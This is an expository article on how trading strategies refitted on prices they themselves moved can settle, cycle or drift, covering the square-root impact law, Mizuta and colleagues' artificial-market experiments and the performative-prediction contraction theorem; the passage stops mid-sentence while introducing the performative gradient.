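# Backtest Optimisation Under Self-Impact, and Learners Trained on Data They Helped Produce

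## Backtests, price impact and the loop between them

A backtest estimates what a trading strategy would have earned on recorded prices, assuming its trades would not have changed those prices. Investment firms run backtests to choose among versions of a strategy before trading one with real money, and they run them again as new prices come in. Some of those new prices are partly the result of the firm's own trades, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. The next backtest therefore uses data that the firm helped produce. The effect of a learner's own actions on the data it later learns from is called self-impact.

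Researchers disagree about where such a loop ends. Mizuta, Yagi and Takashima (2022), in *Instability of financial markets by optimizing investment strategies*, simulated a trader of this kind in an artificial market, and the trader's chosen setting never settled. Theorists who study the same loop in machine learning have proved that repeated retraining settles when the feedback is weak enough. A loop may also settle on a poor strategy. The sign and strength of the feedback explain much of the disagreement, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

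### What a backtest scores

A trading strategy is a rule that turns past prices into orders, and a parameter is a number in the rule that someone has to choose. A simple momentum rule compares today's price with the price n trading days ago. The trader buys if today's price is higher and sells short if it is lower. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The parameter here is n, the look-back window, and changing it can change a purchase into a short sale. For example, the rule might buy a stock that fell for most of a year and partly recovered last month if n = 20, but sell it short if n = 250.

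To score a window, a backtest steps through the record day by day, takes the position the rule dictates and adds up the gains and losses. Suppose a stock closes at 100, 102, 101, 103, 102, 104 and 103 on seven successive days. From the third day on, a trader with n = 1 is on the wrong side of every move and loses 6 per share. A trader with n = 2 holds the stock throughout and gains 2, so n = 2 scores higher. Real searches do the same over thousands of days and many candidate windows. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return over a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

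A profit of two per share does not mean that a trader with a million shares would have made two million. Nobody could have bought that many on the third day without paying more than 101 for many of them, and the price on the fourth day would probably not have been 103 either. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) call the standard method market replay and say its main fault is that the replayed market hardly responds to the strategy under test. They inserted extra purchases, each twice the size of the best standing offer, into a replay of real orders. The price jumped and then moved back towards its old path, because the remaining historical orders kept arriving unchanged. In a second experiment they put a large order into a simulated market of 100 simple artificial traders who could react to it, and the price stabilised at a new level.

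It is hard to say which of the two is closer to the truth because, as Balch and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how a real market would have gone on without the order. In simulation, they could run each market twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without.

The same problem arises in machine learning. According to Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, trading agents commonly learn by trial and error on historical data, which their actions cannot change, before trading in markets where their orders move prices. A large order affects the market directly by using up the best offers, and indirectly when other traders react to the change in waiting orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) simulates both effects because a replay of historical data can include neither. Zhu and Cai (2026),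 in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, list neglected impact among the reasons why even a correctly dated simulation with trading costs can overstate what a strategy would earn. An impact-blind learner is one that takes its data as given, with no model of how its own actions changed them.

### How far a trade moves the price

Price impact is the change in price that a trade itself causes, apart from any information behind it. If a fund buys shortly before good news and the price rises 3%, only part of the rise is impact, and the rest would have happened anyway. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) describes impact as the main source of trading costs for large investors.

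The usual formula is

impact ≈ Y · σ · (Q / V)^c

where Q is the size of the whole order, V the volume that the market trades in a day, σ the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's move), Y a constant of order one and c an exponent close to one half. With c at exactly one half this is the square-root rule. Take a stock with a volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 10 million shares, and set Y to 1. An order for 100,000 shares is 1% of volume, the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, and the impact is 0.2%. An order for 400,000 shares is 4% of volume and has an impact of 0.4%. Four times the order thus moves the price about twice as far, although the total cost, impact times size, goes up about eightfold.

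The evidence for the exponent is unusually good for an economic regularity. Hey and colleagues found c = 0.48 in roughly 190,000 futures orders from one investment firm. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Their 2,299 estimates for liquid stocks average 0.489, and correcting for a small-sample bias raises the average to 0.500. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, also found that a square root fits much better than a straight line for Apple shares. This evidence is weaker because Vasaikar had to reconstruct the orders from anonymous trades.

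How fast an order is traded seems to have surprisingly little effect on its price impact. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The square-root law gives both essentially the same impact. There is no agreed explanation for this, and they spend most of the paper questioning the latest proposal.

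Because impact grows with the square root of order size, cutting an order to a hundredth of its size cuts the impact only to a tenth. For very small orders the relation probably becomes linear, so impact falls in proportion to size. Impact also fades after the trade, so how much of it a later backtest picks up depends on the horizon over which that backtest measures returns.

### Refitting as a map

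In each round of the loop, the trader deploys a parameter, collects the prices that form while it is in use, and refits the parameter to those prices. The trader then deploys the refitted parameter in the next round. If x(t) is the parameter in round t, then x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where the retraining map g takes the deployed parameter to the one that scores best on the data the deployed parameter produced.

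*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same map for predictive models in general. It studies performativity, the effect of a deployed model on the data it has to predict. The refit searches over all candidate parameters but holds the data fixed at what the old parameter produced, as a backtest does. The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so it responds to each deployed model as if it were the first. That is a rough approximation for a market, where yesterday's impact may not have faded by today.

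Near any one value, a smooth map looks like a straight line:

x(t+1) = a + b · x(t)

The feedback slope b is how far the refitted parameter moves per unit change in the deployed one. If b is not 1, refitting leaves exactly one value unchanged, x\* = a / (1 − b). Subtracting x\* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from x\* by b, so after t rounds the distance is b^t times its starting value. In the table, x is a look-back window that starts at 120 days. The first four rows use values of a that make x\* equal to 100, while the last row sets a to 0 and adds a random shock each round.

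| b | Rounds 0 to 4 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120, 110, 105, 102.5, 101.3 | settles smoothly from one side |
| −0.5 | 120, 90, 105, 97.5, 101.3 | settles, overshooting each time |
| −1 | 120, 80, 120, 80, 120 | permanent two-step cycle |
| −1.2 | 120, 76, 128.8, 65.4, 141.5 | swings that grow by a fifth each round |
| 1, with shocks | 120, 123, 117, 118, 111 (one possible run) | drift |

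The modulus, m, is the absolute size of b near the resting value. The loop settles locally if m is below 1 and does not if m is above 1. The growing swings eventually stop growing because the window has a minimum and maximum permitted length. If those limits are 60 and 140 days, the window in the fourth row ends up alternating between them indefinitely. An unstable slope inside fixed limits therefore also produces a cycle, which is more robust than the one in the third row, whose width depends on where the trader started.

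A cycle is easy to confuse with drift because the parameter keeps moving in both. In a cycle, each move leads to a move back, as when a window that is too long in one round produces data that favour a short one in the next. In drift, nothing pushes the parameter back. With b = 1, each shock stays in the parameter permanently, so if the shocks have a standard deviation of 5 days, the typical distance from the start is 10 days after four rounds and 50 after a hundred. With b = 0.5, the same shocks would leave the window scattered around 100 with a standard deviation of about 6 days, however many rounds passed. Successive changes alternate in sign in a two-step cycle, whereas in a random walk the last change does not help predict the next, so checking them is a practical way to distinguish the two.

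A straight line can't always describe how the best-scoring window responds to prices, because that window can jump. If windows of 30 and 200 days score almost equally well, a tiny change in prices can change which one scores best.

### Why the feedback can have either sign

Negative feedback arises when a trade reduces the gain it was meant to capture. Suppose a price pattern pays 1% per trade when nobody exploits it, and every 1% of daily volume that a trader puts into it reduces the gain by 0.1 percentage points. This linear impact is a simplification; square-root impact would reduce the gain more at small sizes. The parameter is now the position size, which the trader sets at 5% of daily volume for each percentage point of gain in the latest backtest. The first backtest shows a gain of 1%, so the trader puts in 5% of volume. The new record shows a gain of only 0.5%, so the size drops to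 2.5%. The gain then recovers to 0.75%, the size rises to 3.75%, and the sequence converges on 3.33%. Here b is −0.5. A trader who puts in 12% of volume per point has b = −1.2. This trader starts at 12%, which turns the gain into a loss, and stays out in the next round. The pattern then returns, the trader goes back in with 12%, and the cycle repeats.

Positive feedback arises when a purchase raises the value of what the buyer already holds, and the gain is then mistaken for skill. In *Ponzi Funds*, Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024) describe an exchange-traded fund with holdings worth 20 times the daily trading in the stocks concerned. Whenever investors added 1% to the fund, it had to buy 20% of a day's volume. By the square-root rule, that pushes prices up by about 45% of a normal day's move, which raises the fund's reported return. Across US exchange-traded funds, they found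 that investors put in new money just as readily after returns from such pressure as after returns from other causes. The loop has the same form as one that refits a look-back window, except that the investors are refitting an allocation.

Such gains exist largely on paper. In *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012) object to valuing holdings at the current market price because selling them would push that price down. In a talk whose abstract Imperial College London published, Kevin Webster proves for one standard impact model that a trader's own impact mechanically inflates paper profit, and that the inflated part either fades over time or disappears when the holdings are sold. The sign of b can therefore depend on when it is measured. Van der Beck and colleagues estimate that about half of the first day's impact reverses within five to ten days,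 so a score computed on the day of purchase rewards the buyer for raising the price, even though part of that rise will be gone two weeks later.

Both negative and positive feedback occur outside finance. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe negative feedback in a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. They also describe positive feedback in lending, where a lender charges a customer a higher interest rate because its model rates the customer as risky, and the higher rate makes the customer more likely to default.

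### Settling, still prices and a good answer

Mizuta and colleagues distinguish between whether a strategy's parameter settles and whether prices do. They place an unstable parameter one level above unstable prices. A parameter such as a look-back window can stay constant while prices never reach an equilibrium, because the other traders differ among themselves and keep trading. Fluctuating prices are therefore not evidence that any strategy's window is cycling.

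Even if repeated refitting settles on a parameter, that parameter may not be a good one. A "performatively stable" point is a parameter that doesn't change when it is refitted on data it helped produce. A "performatively optimal" point is the parameter that performs best once its effect on the data is counted. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither implies the other.

The cautious trader above shows the gap between a stable size and an optimal one. Suppose the trader wants to maximise gain times size, minus a risk charge equal to the size squared divided by ten. For any fixed gain, the best size is then 5% of volume per point of gain, which is the rule the trader was following. The loop settles at 3.33% of volume with a score of 1.11, although holding 2.5% would score 1.25. A refit would move the trader away from 2.5%, because the record at that size shows a gain of 0.75%,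 for which the backtest gives a size of 3.75%. One refit is enough to check that a point is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other size would have done on the prices it would itself have produced, and the record does not contain those prices.

### Overfitting is a different fault

Backtests have a better-known defect, overfitting, which occurs even without price impact. If a trader tries enough versions of a strategy on the same historical data, one will fit the noise. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated that the best of ten strategies with no skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on a year of data, though the true value for all ten is zero. With five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions is almost certain to find a worthless one with a backtested Sharpe ratio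 of 1. Even a single strategy can be overfitted. In a case study in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025), a strategy fitted to ten years of data was expected to keep only 30% of its backtested Sharpe ratio on new data.

More historical data reduces overfitting, which harms small and large traders equally, but it does not remove self-impact, which grows with order size. The usual safeguard is to test the strategy on historical data that was not used in the fitting. This catches many overfitted strategies, though less reliably when someone has tried a great many. It cannot catch self-impact, because the held-out prices are also fixed and do not respond to the strategy's orders.

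The two faults are harder to distinguish in a live trading record. Even when a trader has no impact (b = 0), each new stretch of prices contains new chance patterns, so the best-scoring window will shift at each refit. To establish self-impact, one therefore has to show that the window's changes depend on what the trader did in the previous round, not just that the window changes.

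## The case that a backtesting trader never settles

Mizuta and colleagues isolated self-impact by repeatedly simulating the same stretch of trading, with the ordinary traders using the same random numbers in every run. A strategy with no price impact would therefore face the same prices each time, and a reliable search would pick the same window at every refit, but in their simulation the window kept changing.

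### The simulated market

The market has one stock and 1,000 ordinary agents, who take turns placing an order for one share. Each of these orders counts as one tick, so a full round takes 1,000 ticks. The market is a continuous double auction, as on most stock exchanges, so a trade takes place whenever one agent's buying price reaches another's selling price. An unmatched order waits for up to 10,000 ticks.

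Each agent forecasts the stock's return, r, as a weighted average:

r = (w1 · ln(F / P) + w2 · ln(P / P′) + w3 · ε) / (w1 + w2 + w3)

Here P is the latest price, F is a fundamental value that stays at 10,000, P′ is the price some number of ticks ago, and ε is random noise. The first term pulls the forecast towards the fundamental value and the second extends the recent trend. At the start of the simulation each agent draws its own weights, with w1 and w3 between 0 and 1 and w2 between 0 and 100. It also draws how far back it looks, up to 10,000 ticks.

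For example, an agent with weights of 0.5, 50 and 0.5 sees the price rise from 9,800 to 9,900 and draws a noise term of 0.01. It forecasts a further rise of about 1%, nearly all of it from the trend term, so it expects a price of about 10,001. It then picks an order price at random within 1,000 of that figure, and offers to buy if the pick is below the expected price or sell if it is above.

Mizuta and colleagues added two strategy traders to this crowd. The momentum trader uses the simple momentum rule, holding 100 shares or selling 100 short. The reversal trader does the opposite, with its own window. Both can trade after each full round of ordinary agents, and they trade immediately at the best waiting prices. To switch from long to short, a trader must sell 200 shares at once. This is a very large trade for this market, because all the ordinary agents together placed orders for only 1,000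 shares in the preceding round, and many of those would have found no match.

The first run lasts 20 million ticks and excludes the strategy traders. Each of them then backtests on the recorded prices to find the most profitable window between 100 and 300,000 ticks. The second run includes the traders with the windows they chose. They then search again on the new prices, and the process repeats. Shares a trader still holds at the end of a run count at the fundamental value of 10,000 instead of the last market price, so a trader cannot show a profit just by pushing up the closing price.

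The search uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 200 candidate windows, evenly spaced over the permitted range, and moves them 50 times. In each move, a candidate keeps most of its previous motion. It is also drawn towards the best window it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Random factors set the strength of the two pulls.

### A cycle with one trader, irregular movement with two

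When the momentum trader was alone, its window never settled. After a number of rounds it returned to an earlier value, and from then on it cycled. The trader also made price swings larger. When the reversal trader was in the market too, both traders' windows moved irregularly and did not fall into a cycle like this. The momentum trader earned more in that case than it did alone.

Mizuta (2022), in *Do new investment strategies take existing strategies' returns*, also found that last result in a simpler setting, where a trend follower and a short-term reversal trader each hold at most one share and never change their settings. Averaged over 100 sets of random numbers, the trend follower's return rose from 90% alone to 105% alongside the reversal trader, whose own return rose from 265% to 293%. Mizuta attributes the gains to both traders using up waiting orders, so the next order moves the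 price further. The larger swings then give both strategies more chances to trade.

In the same study, the trend follower would have returned 79% on fixed prices from a market with neither trader in it, but it earned 90% when it actually traded. Ignoring impact therefore made the estimate too low, whereas the usual worry is that backtests are too optimistic.

Mizuta and colleagues sort markets into four cases. In the first, the strategy's window settles and prices reach an equilibrium. In the second, the window settles but prices keep moving. Prices also keep moving in the other two, but the window cycles in the third and moves irregularly in the fourth. The lone momentum trader falls in the third case and the pair in the fourth. Many earlier artificial markets belong to the second case. Some had traders who adjusted their strategies to short-term price movements, but according to Mizuta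 and colleagues, none had a trader who searched for the single best parameter over a whole run.

They call an unstable parameter "one level higher" than unstable prices, apparently because the traders' rules are fixed in the second case, so one might work out from them how prices behave. In the third and fourth cases, the rules change too.

### Three windows with no resting place

An invented example with only three windows to choose from shows how a trader can search perfectly and still never settle. Each row of the table gives the backtest profits of all three windows on the prices that form while the trader is using the window named in the left column.

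| Window in use | Profit of 20 days | Profit of 60 days | Profit of 200 days | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 3 | 5 | 2 | 60 days |
| 60 days | 2 | 3 | 5 | 200 days |
| 200 days | 5 | 2 | 3 | 20 days |

A trader who starts with 20 days moves to 60, then to 200, then back to 20. There is no stable point, because in no row does the window in use have the highest profit. At each refit the trader expects a profit of 5 but then earns 3. The trader would also earn 3 by keeping any one window, so in this example the cycle adds only the trouble of switching, and the harm comes from believing the forecast of 5.

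This differs from the straight-line maps with growing swings, which had a resting value that the loop moved away from. Any continuous retraining map on a limited range of windows has at least one such value, because a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it must meet it. But the best-scoring window can jump, as it does in the table, and the curve can then skip over the diagonal. The cycle that Mizuta and colleagues found is compatible with either explanation. They started their loop from only one place, so a stable window may exist that this path never reached. Deploying windows from across the whole range and checking whether refitting selects any of them again would provide more evidence.

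### When randomising or averaging helps

A trader who mixes the three windows can have a resting point even though no single window is one. Suppose the trader divides the period into many long stretches, picks a window at random for each, and runs the backtest on all the stretches together. If the trader uses each window a third of the time, the 20-day window has an average profit of (3 + 2 + 5) / 3, or 3.33, and so do the other two. The backtest then gives no reason to change the proportions.

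This works far beyond the example. If the pooled profits change continuously with the proportions, at least one set of proportions remains optimal when the trader refits on the data it produced. The same argument proves that every finite game has an equilibrium when players can randomise. In practice, though, a tie gives the trader no reason to keep the proportions either, and a trader who breaks ties by choosing the shortest window will return to the cycle at once. The stretches also have to be long compared with the windows, or the impact of one window will carry over into the next stretch. A run of 20 million ticks has room for only 66 stretches of 300,000 ticks, the longest window that Mizuta and colleagues allowed.

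Averaging over past rounds is easier to carry out. The trader still uses one window at a time but runs the backtest on the pooled prices of all rounds so far, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. With the profits in the table and a start at 20 days, the trader soon stays with each window for three rounds before moving on. After 18 rounds the trader has used the three windows 7, 5 and 6 times. The mixture gradually settles at a third each, although the trader never stops switching windows.

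Even the mixture may not settle. If each 2 in the table is replaced with a 0 and the trader keeps the current window in a tie, the first stay, at 60 days, lasts 3 rounds, and the next four last 7, 13, 22 and 35. The stays lengthen because, as the pooled record grows, it takes more new data to outweigh the old. *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) gives the exact condition, which Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved in 1995 for a continuous-time version of the rule. Each row has a gain from switching to the best window and a loss from switching to the worst. If the product of the three losses exceeds the product of the three gains, the shares cycle for ever; otherwise they approach the resting mixture. In the original table the gains are 2 and the losses 1, so the products are 8 and 1 and the shares settle. In the altered table the losses are 3, so their product is 27, and each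 window's share ends up swinging between about 21% and 47%.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) traces this kind of failure to a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. In Shapley's game, players who learn from past play spiral away from the only equilibrium and into a cycle of six steps. Until then, many had believed that such players would always end up at an equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an efficient test for which cycles attract play from a whole range of starting points. They show that one large class of cycles always does, so these cycles do not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. They also mention a game in which players can earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium, so a parameter that never settles does not necessarily mean poor results.

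A trader could also move only part of the way to each new window. This can reduce overshooting, but it cannot create a window to settle on where none existed, because any window left unchanged by a partial move would also be left unchanged by a full one.

### How long can irregular movement last?

The following argument needs only the design that Mizuta and colleagues published, though they do not make it themselves. If windows are whole numbers of ticks, there are 299,901 possible windows from 100 to 300,000 ticks. The market's random numbers are the same in every run, so the window in use fully determines the prices. If the search always picks the same window for the same prices, the window in use also determines the next one. Because the number of windows is finite, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat from there, so it ends in either a fixed point or a cycle.

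The main finding for the lone trader is therefore that its window failed to settle, since a window that does not settle would be expected to cycle. With two traders, the next pair of windows depends on both current windows, and there are about 90 billion possible pairs. The same argument implies that the two windows cannot move irregularly for ever, so Mizuta and colleagues may have seen the long approach to a cycle or even to a fixed point.

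A rough estimate of how long a cycle could take to appear comes from assuming that each state leads to another chosen at random. The first repeat would then come after about 690 rounds on average for the lone trader's 299,901 states, and after about 376,000 for the pair's 90 billion. The paper's price chart uses the window that the lone trader reached after 50 optimisations. If the sequences ran for about that long, the lone trader repeated itself much sooner than the estimate, perhaps because the backtests mostly select the same few windows. The pair did not repeat in that time, but this would be expected even if it were heading for a cycle. The third and fourth cases in the scheme could then be the same behaviour observed for different lengths of time.

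All this assumes that the search gives the same answer for the same prices, and the paper does not specify whether it does. The random numbers it lists as fixed between runs are those of the ordinary agents, and the list does not include the random factors in the particle swarm. If these were redrawn at each refit, the same prices could lead to different windows, and the search alone could keep the movement irregular for ever.

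There is some reason to take this seriously, since the search tries at most roughly 10,000 windows, or one in thirty. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018), a survey, notes that a candidate in a particle swarm search may also settle too early at a point that isn't the best. With the settings in the 2022 paper, the opposite problem looks more likely. If the two points that attract a candidate stay where they are, its average swing around them shrinks by only about a fifth in 50 moves, so many candidates will still have been moving widely when the search stopped.

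The lone trader's cycle is evidence that the search worked well enough in that case, since frequent random errors would have broken up the cycle. There is no similar evidence for the pair. A simple test would be to run the search several times on the same recorded prices and see whether the answer changes.

Game theory gives a separate reason to expect that two traders who refit against each other may never settle. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated two-player games at random and looked for cycles in which each player keeps giving the best reply to the other's last move. Such cycles became more common as the number of moves grew and as the players' interests became more opposed. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games had at least one such cycle. These cycles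 also predicted fairly well how often six more realistic learning rules failed to converge.

Mizuta's two traders have far more than ten moves, which points towards cycles. But they are not clearly opponents, since the momentum trader earned more when the other was present. Also, a player in these games who works out a best reply knows what each move would earn against the other's last move, whereas a backtesting trader scores every window on prices that only one of those windows helped to make. The result for random games is therefore at most suggestive here.

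### Trade size and later work

Both strategy traders hold 100 shares throughout. In this design, a trader with no impact settles at once and a trader with 100 shares does not, so the behaviour must change at some strength of feedback in between. Mizuta and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with smaller positions, so they did not measure where that change occurs.

The behaviour of the ordinary agents may matter as much as the size of the trade. With average weights, the trend term makes up about 98% of an ordinary agent's forecast, so a large purchase that starts a rise can lead many others to buy. Without the strategy traders, the kurtosis of returns, a measure of how common extreme moves are, was 18.3. It was about 4 in Mizuta's study of the two one-share traders, which limited the trend weight to 10 instead of 100. The runs in that study were also much shorter, which may explain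 part of the difference. Real markets vary enough to include both figures, but a trader of the same size might settle in a calmer market.

The 2022 paper also describes only one set of random numbers for the re-optimisation experiment, so it is unclear how often the lone trader's window would cycle in other simulated histories. The loop takes the trader back through the same 20 million ticks every time, whereas a real trader refits on a new period with new events. Repeating the period makes it possible to isolate self-impact, but it means the sequence of windows is not a forecast of what one trader would do from year to year.

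Mizuta and Yagi (2026) came closest to testing trade size. In *Is an investor stolen their profits by mimic investors?*, they used the same kinds of ordinary agents and added up to 99 trend followers, each trading one share and using a window of 100,000 ticks. Together these hold almost as much as the momentum trader of 2022, although their orders arrive at different moments in each round. As more trend followers were added, prices swung more and each trend follower earned more on average. Mizuta and Yagi also added traders who buy below the fundamental value and sell above it. Prices became steadier and these traders' profits fell, because their own purchases closed the gap they were trading on.

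None of the added traders ever refits its window, so the study does not show at what size a window starts to cycle. It does raise the question of why the trader in the earlier result does not keep its window, if trend following makes trend following more profitable. The likely answer is that a backtest compares windows with one another. A trader's orders can raise the profit of the window in use but raise another window's profit by more, and the next refit will then choose the other window.

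The re-optimisation experiment does not seem to have become a line of research. *A Brief Review of recent Artificial Market Simulation (Agent-Based Model, ABM) Studies* (Mizuta, 2016, last revised November 2025) lists price limits, short-selling rules, tick sizes and dark pools among its main topics, and does not name unstable optimisation. Existing methods would be enough to repeat the experiment with smaller traders and many sets of random numbers, or to compare the backtesting trader with one that learns inside the simulated market, as in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020).

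### Can prices have stable laws?

Mizuta and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from the unstable windows. They write that prices produced by such strategies are "highly unlikely to be predicted and have stable laws written by equations". They even doubt that financial markets obey the uniformity of nature, the principle that the same causes keep having the same effects.

The paper's experiment does not support this conclusion well. When the lone trader's window returns to an earlier value, the whole run repeats exactly, because nothing else in the market has changed. Anyone who watched one full cycle could predict every price in the next. A real market has news and other surprises, but those would make prices hard to predict whether or not anyone's window settled.

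Prices can also move irregularly under fixed laws. *Intermittent chaos in a model of financial markets with heterogeneous agents* models a market with one group of traders who buy below a fundamental value and sell above it, another group who follow estimated trends, and a market maker who raises the price when buyers outnumber sellers. The equations never change, but the prices they produce can be chaotic. When they are, long-range forecasts fail, even though the equations fit in a few lines.

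Mizuta and colleagues also rely on stable regularities to check their model. They test whether it reproduces fat tails (extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution predicts) and volatility clustering (large moves tend to follow large moves). They choose these patterns because both appear in any asset and any period. They would presumably reply that the patterns always exist but vary in strength, since kurtosis in real markets ranges from about 1 to 100.

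The square-root rule for price impact is harder to accommodate, because its exponent is stable. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the rule "one of the most robust empirical regularities discovered in the last 30 years". Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent for each stock and also for each of 1,293 active traders on the Tokyo exchange. Across traders it averaged 0.493, and the differences between them were about as large as chance alone would produce. The relation between order size and price held even though these traders followed many different strategies and a good number of them must have refitted their models over the eight years.

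It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a forecast which depends on traders' current settings will go out of date when they change them. If a fund's 60-day rule creates a pattern in prices, that pattern may disappear once the fund moves to 200 days. But this can happen after a single refit, even if the fund then keeps its new window permanently, so it does not show that the fund never settles.

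## The case that retraining settles when feedback is weak or damped

The momentum trader that Mizuta and colleagues simulated never stopped changing its window, but many loops of the same form do settle. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved the first general condition under which this happens. The data must respond weakly enough to the deployed model, relative to how tightly those data constrain the refitted one. Loops that fail this condition can often still settle if the learner takes smaller steps or large parameters are penalised.

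### The contraction theorem

The theory starts from a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the probability distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameter θ is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, and refitting chooses the θ with the lowest average loss. For a trader, the loss is minus the backtest score.

The condition depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the distribution can move when the deployed parameter changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameter changes. The curvature, γ, is the slowest rate at which the loss steepens as the parameter moves away from its best value. A loss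 with positive γ is strongly convex and has a single minimum.

By the theorem, one refit multiplies the distance between any two parameters by at most εβ/γ. The proof starts with two deployed parameters, θ and θ′, and the distance d between their refits, G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. On the data from θ, the average loss has its minimum at G(θ). At G(θ′), a distance d away, its slope is therefore at least γd.
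2. On the data from θ′, the slope at G(θ′) is zero, because that is where the refit stopped.
3. The two distributions differ by at most ε·|θ − θ′|, so the two slopes differ by at most εβ·|θ − θ′|.
4. It follows that γd ≤ εβ·|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ gives the result.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each refit moves the parameter less than the one before, and retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting value.

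In a market example, the cautious trader from the first section has a loss of x²/10 − gx, where x is the position and g is the gain. Each extra 1% of volume lowers the gain by 0.1 points, so ε is 0.1. The slope of the loss is x/5 − g, which changes by 1 per unit of g and by 0.2 per unit of x, so β is 1 and γ is 0.2. The product εβ/γ is then 0.5, which equals the size of the feedback slope found earlier. The trader who put in 12% of volume per point behaves as if the risk charge were x²/24, which lowers γ to 1/12 and raises the product to 1.2. Both traders face the same price impact, but only the second fails to settle, because that trader is less averse to risk.

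A loop with a modulus just below 1 settles slowly. Reducing the distance to the stable point by a factor of 100 takes 7 rounds with a modulus of 0.5, 44 with 0.9 and 459 with 0.99. The theory does not specify how long a round lasts. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may need years to work out what raises their score under a new model.

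Data requirements also grow near the boundary. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies models that give a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. Meeting this guarantee at the stable point takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, where L is the paper's measure of sensitivity. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. Once L reaches 1, no method can meet the guarantee in every environment unless it can return the set of all possible answers, which is useless.

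### What fails beyond the boundary

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. Refitting turns θ into 1 + εθ, so the modulus is ε. If ε = 1, every refit adds 1 and no stable point exists. If ε = 1.2, a stable point exists at −5, but a parameter that starts anywhere else moves further from it with each refit. The feedback in this example is positive, while negative feedback of the same strength produces the growing swings described in the first section. The theorem does not distinguish between them because it depends only on the size of the response.

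Without curvature, even very weak feedback can keep the loop moving. Let the parameter θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be yθ, and let the outcome y be εθ, with ε positive. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the refit sets θ to −1. The next outcome is then negative, and the refit sets θ to 1. The loop swings between the two ends however small ε is, because the loss doesn't penalise extreme values. A trader with no risk penalty who always takes the largest permitted position on the side the last backtest favoured will swing in the same way if the trader's own impact is enough to determine that side. A loss with a sharp corner can cause similar swings, also for any positive ε.

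The condition guarantees that retraining settles, but a loop that violates it may settle anyway. Perdomo and colleagues tested it on records of 18,357 loan applicants, with simulated applicants who could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Repeated refitting settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity and failed to settle at high sensitivity. Taking a single gradient step per round (a small move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest) also settled at low sensitivities, though none of the values they tried was low enough for their theorem to guarantee it.

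The applicants' reactions in this test came from a formula. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to different deployed models. They explain that one would be hard to collect because it would cover only the models that somebody had deployed. The theorem is therefore much better established than the values of ε needed to determine whether it applies.

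### How far the stable point is from the best one

Under similar conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. Moving a distance d from a stable point raises the loss by at least γd²/2 if the data stay as they are, and the data's response can lower it by at most Lεd. The move can therefore lower the loss overall only if d is no more than 2Lε/γ.

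The bound can be too loose to help. If the cautious trader may hold between 0 and 5% of daily volume, L is 5 and the bound is 5 percentage points, which is the entire permitted range. The stable size is 3.33% and the optimal size is 2.5%, so the true gap is 0.83 percentage points.

With negative feedback, this trader holds too much. Positive feedback can have the opposite effect, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of predicting a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. Refitting leaves θ too small, because a larger θ would bias the coin further and make it easier to predict.

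The difference between the two points is easiest to see in the slope of the loss that a deployed model actually incurs. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, call this slope the performative gradient and split it in two:

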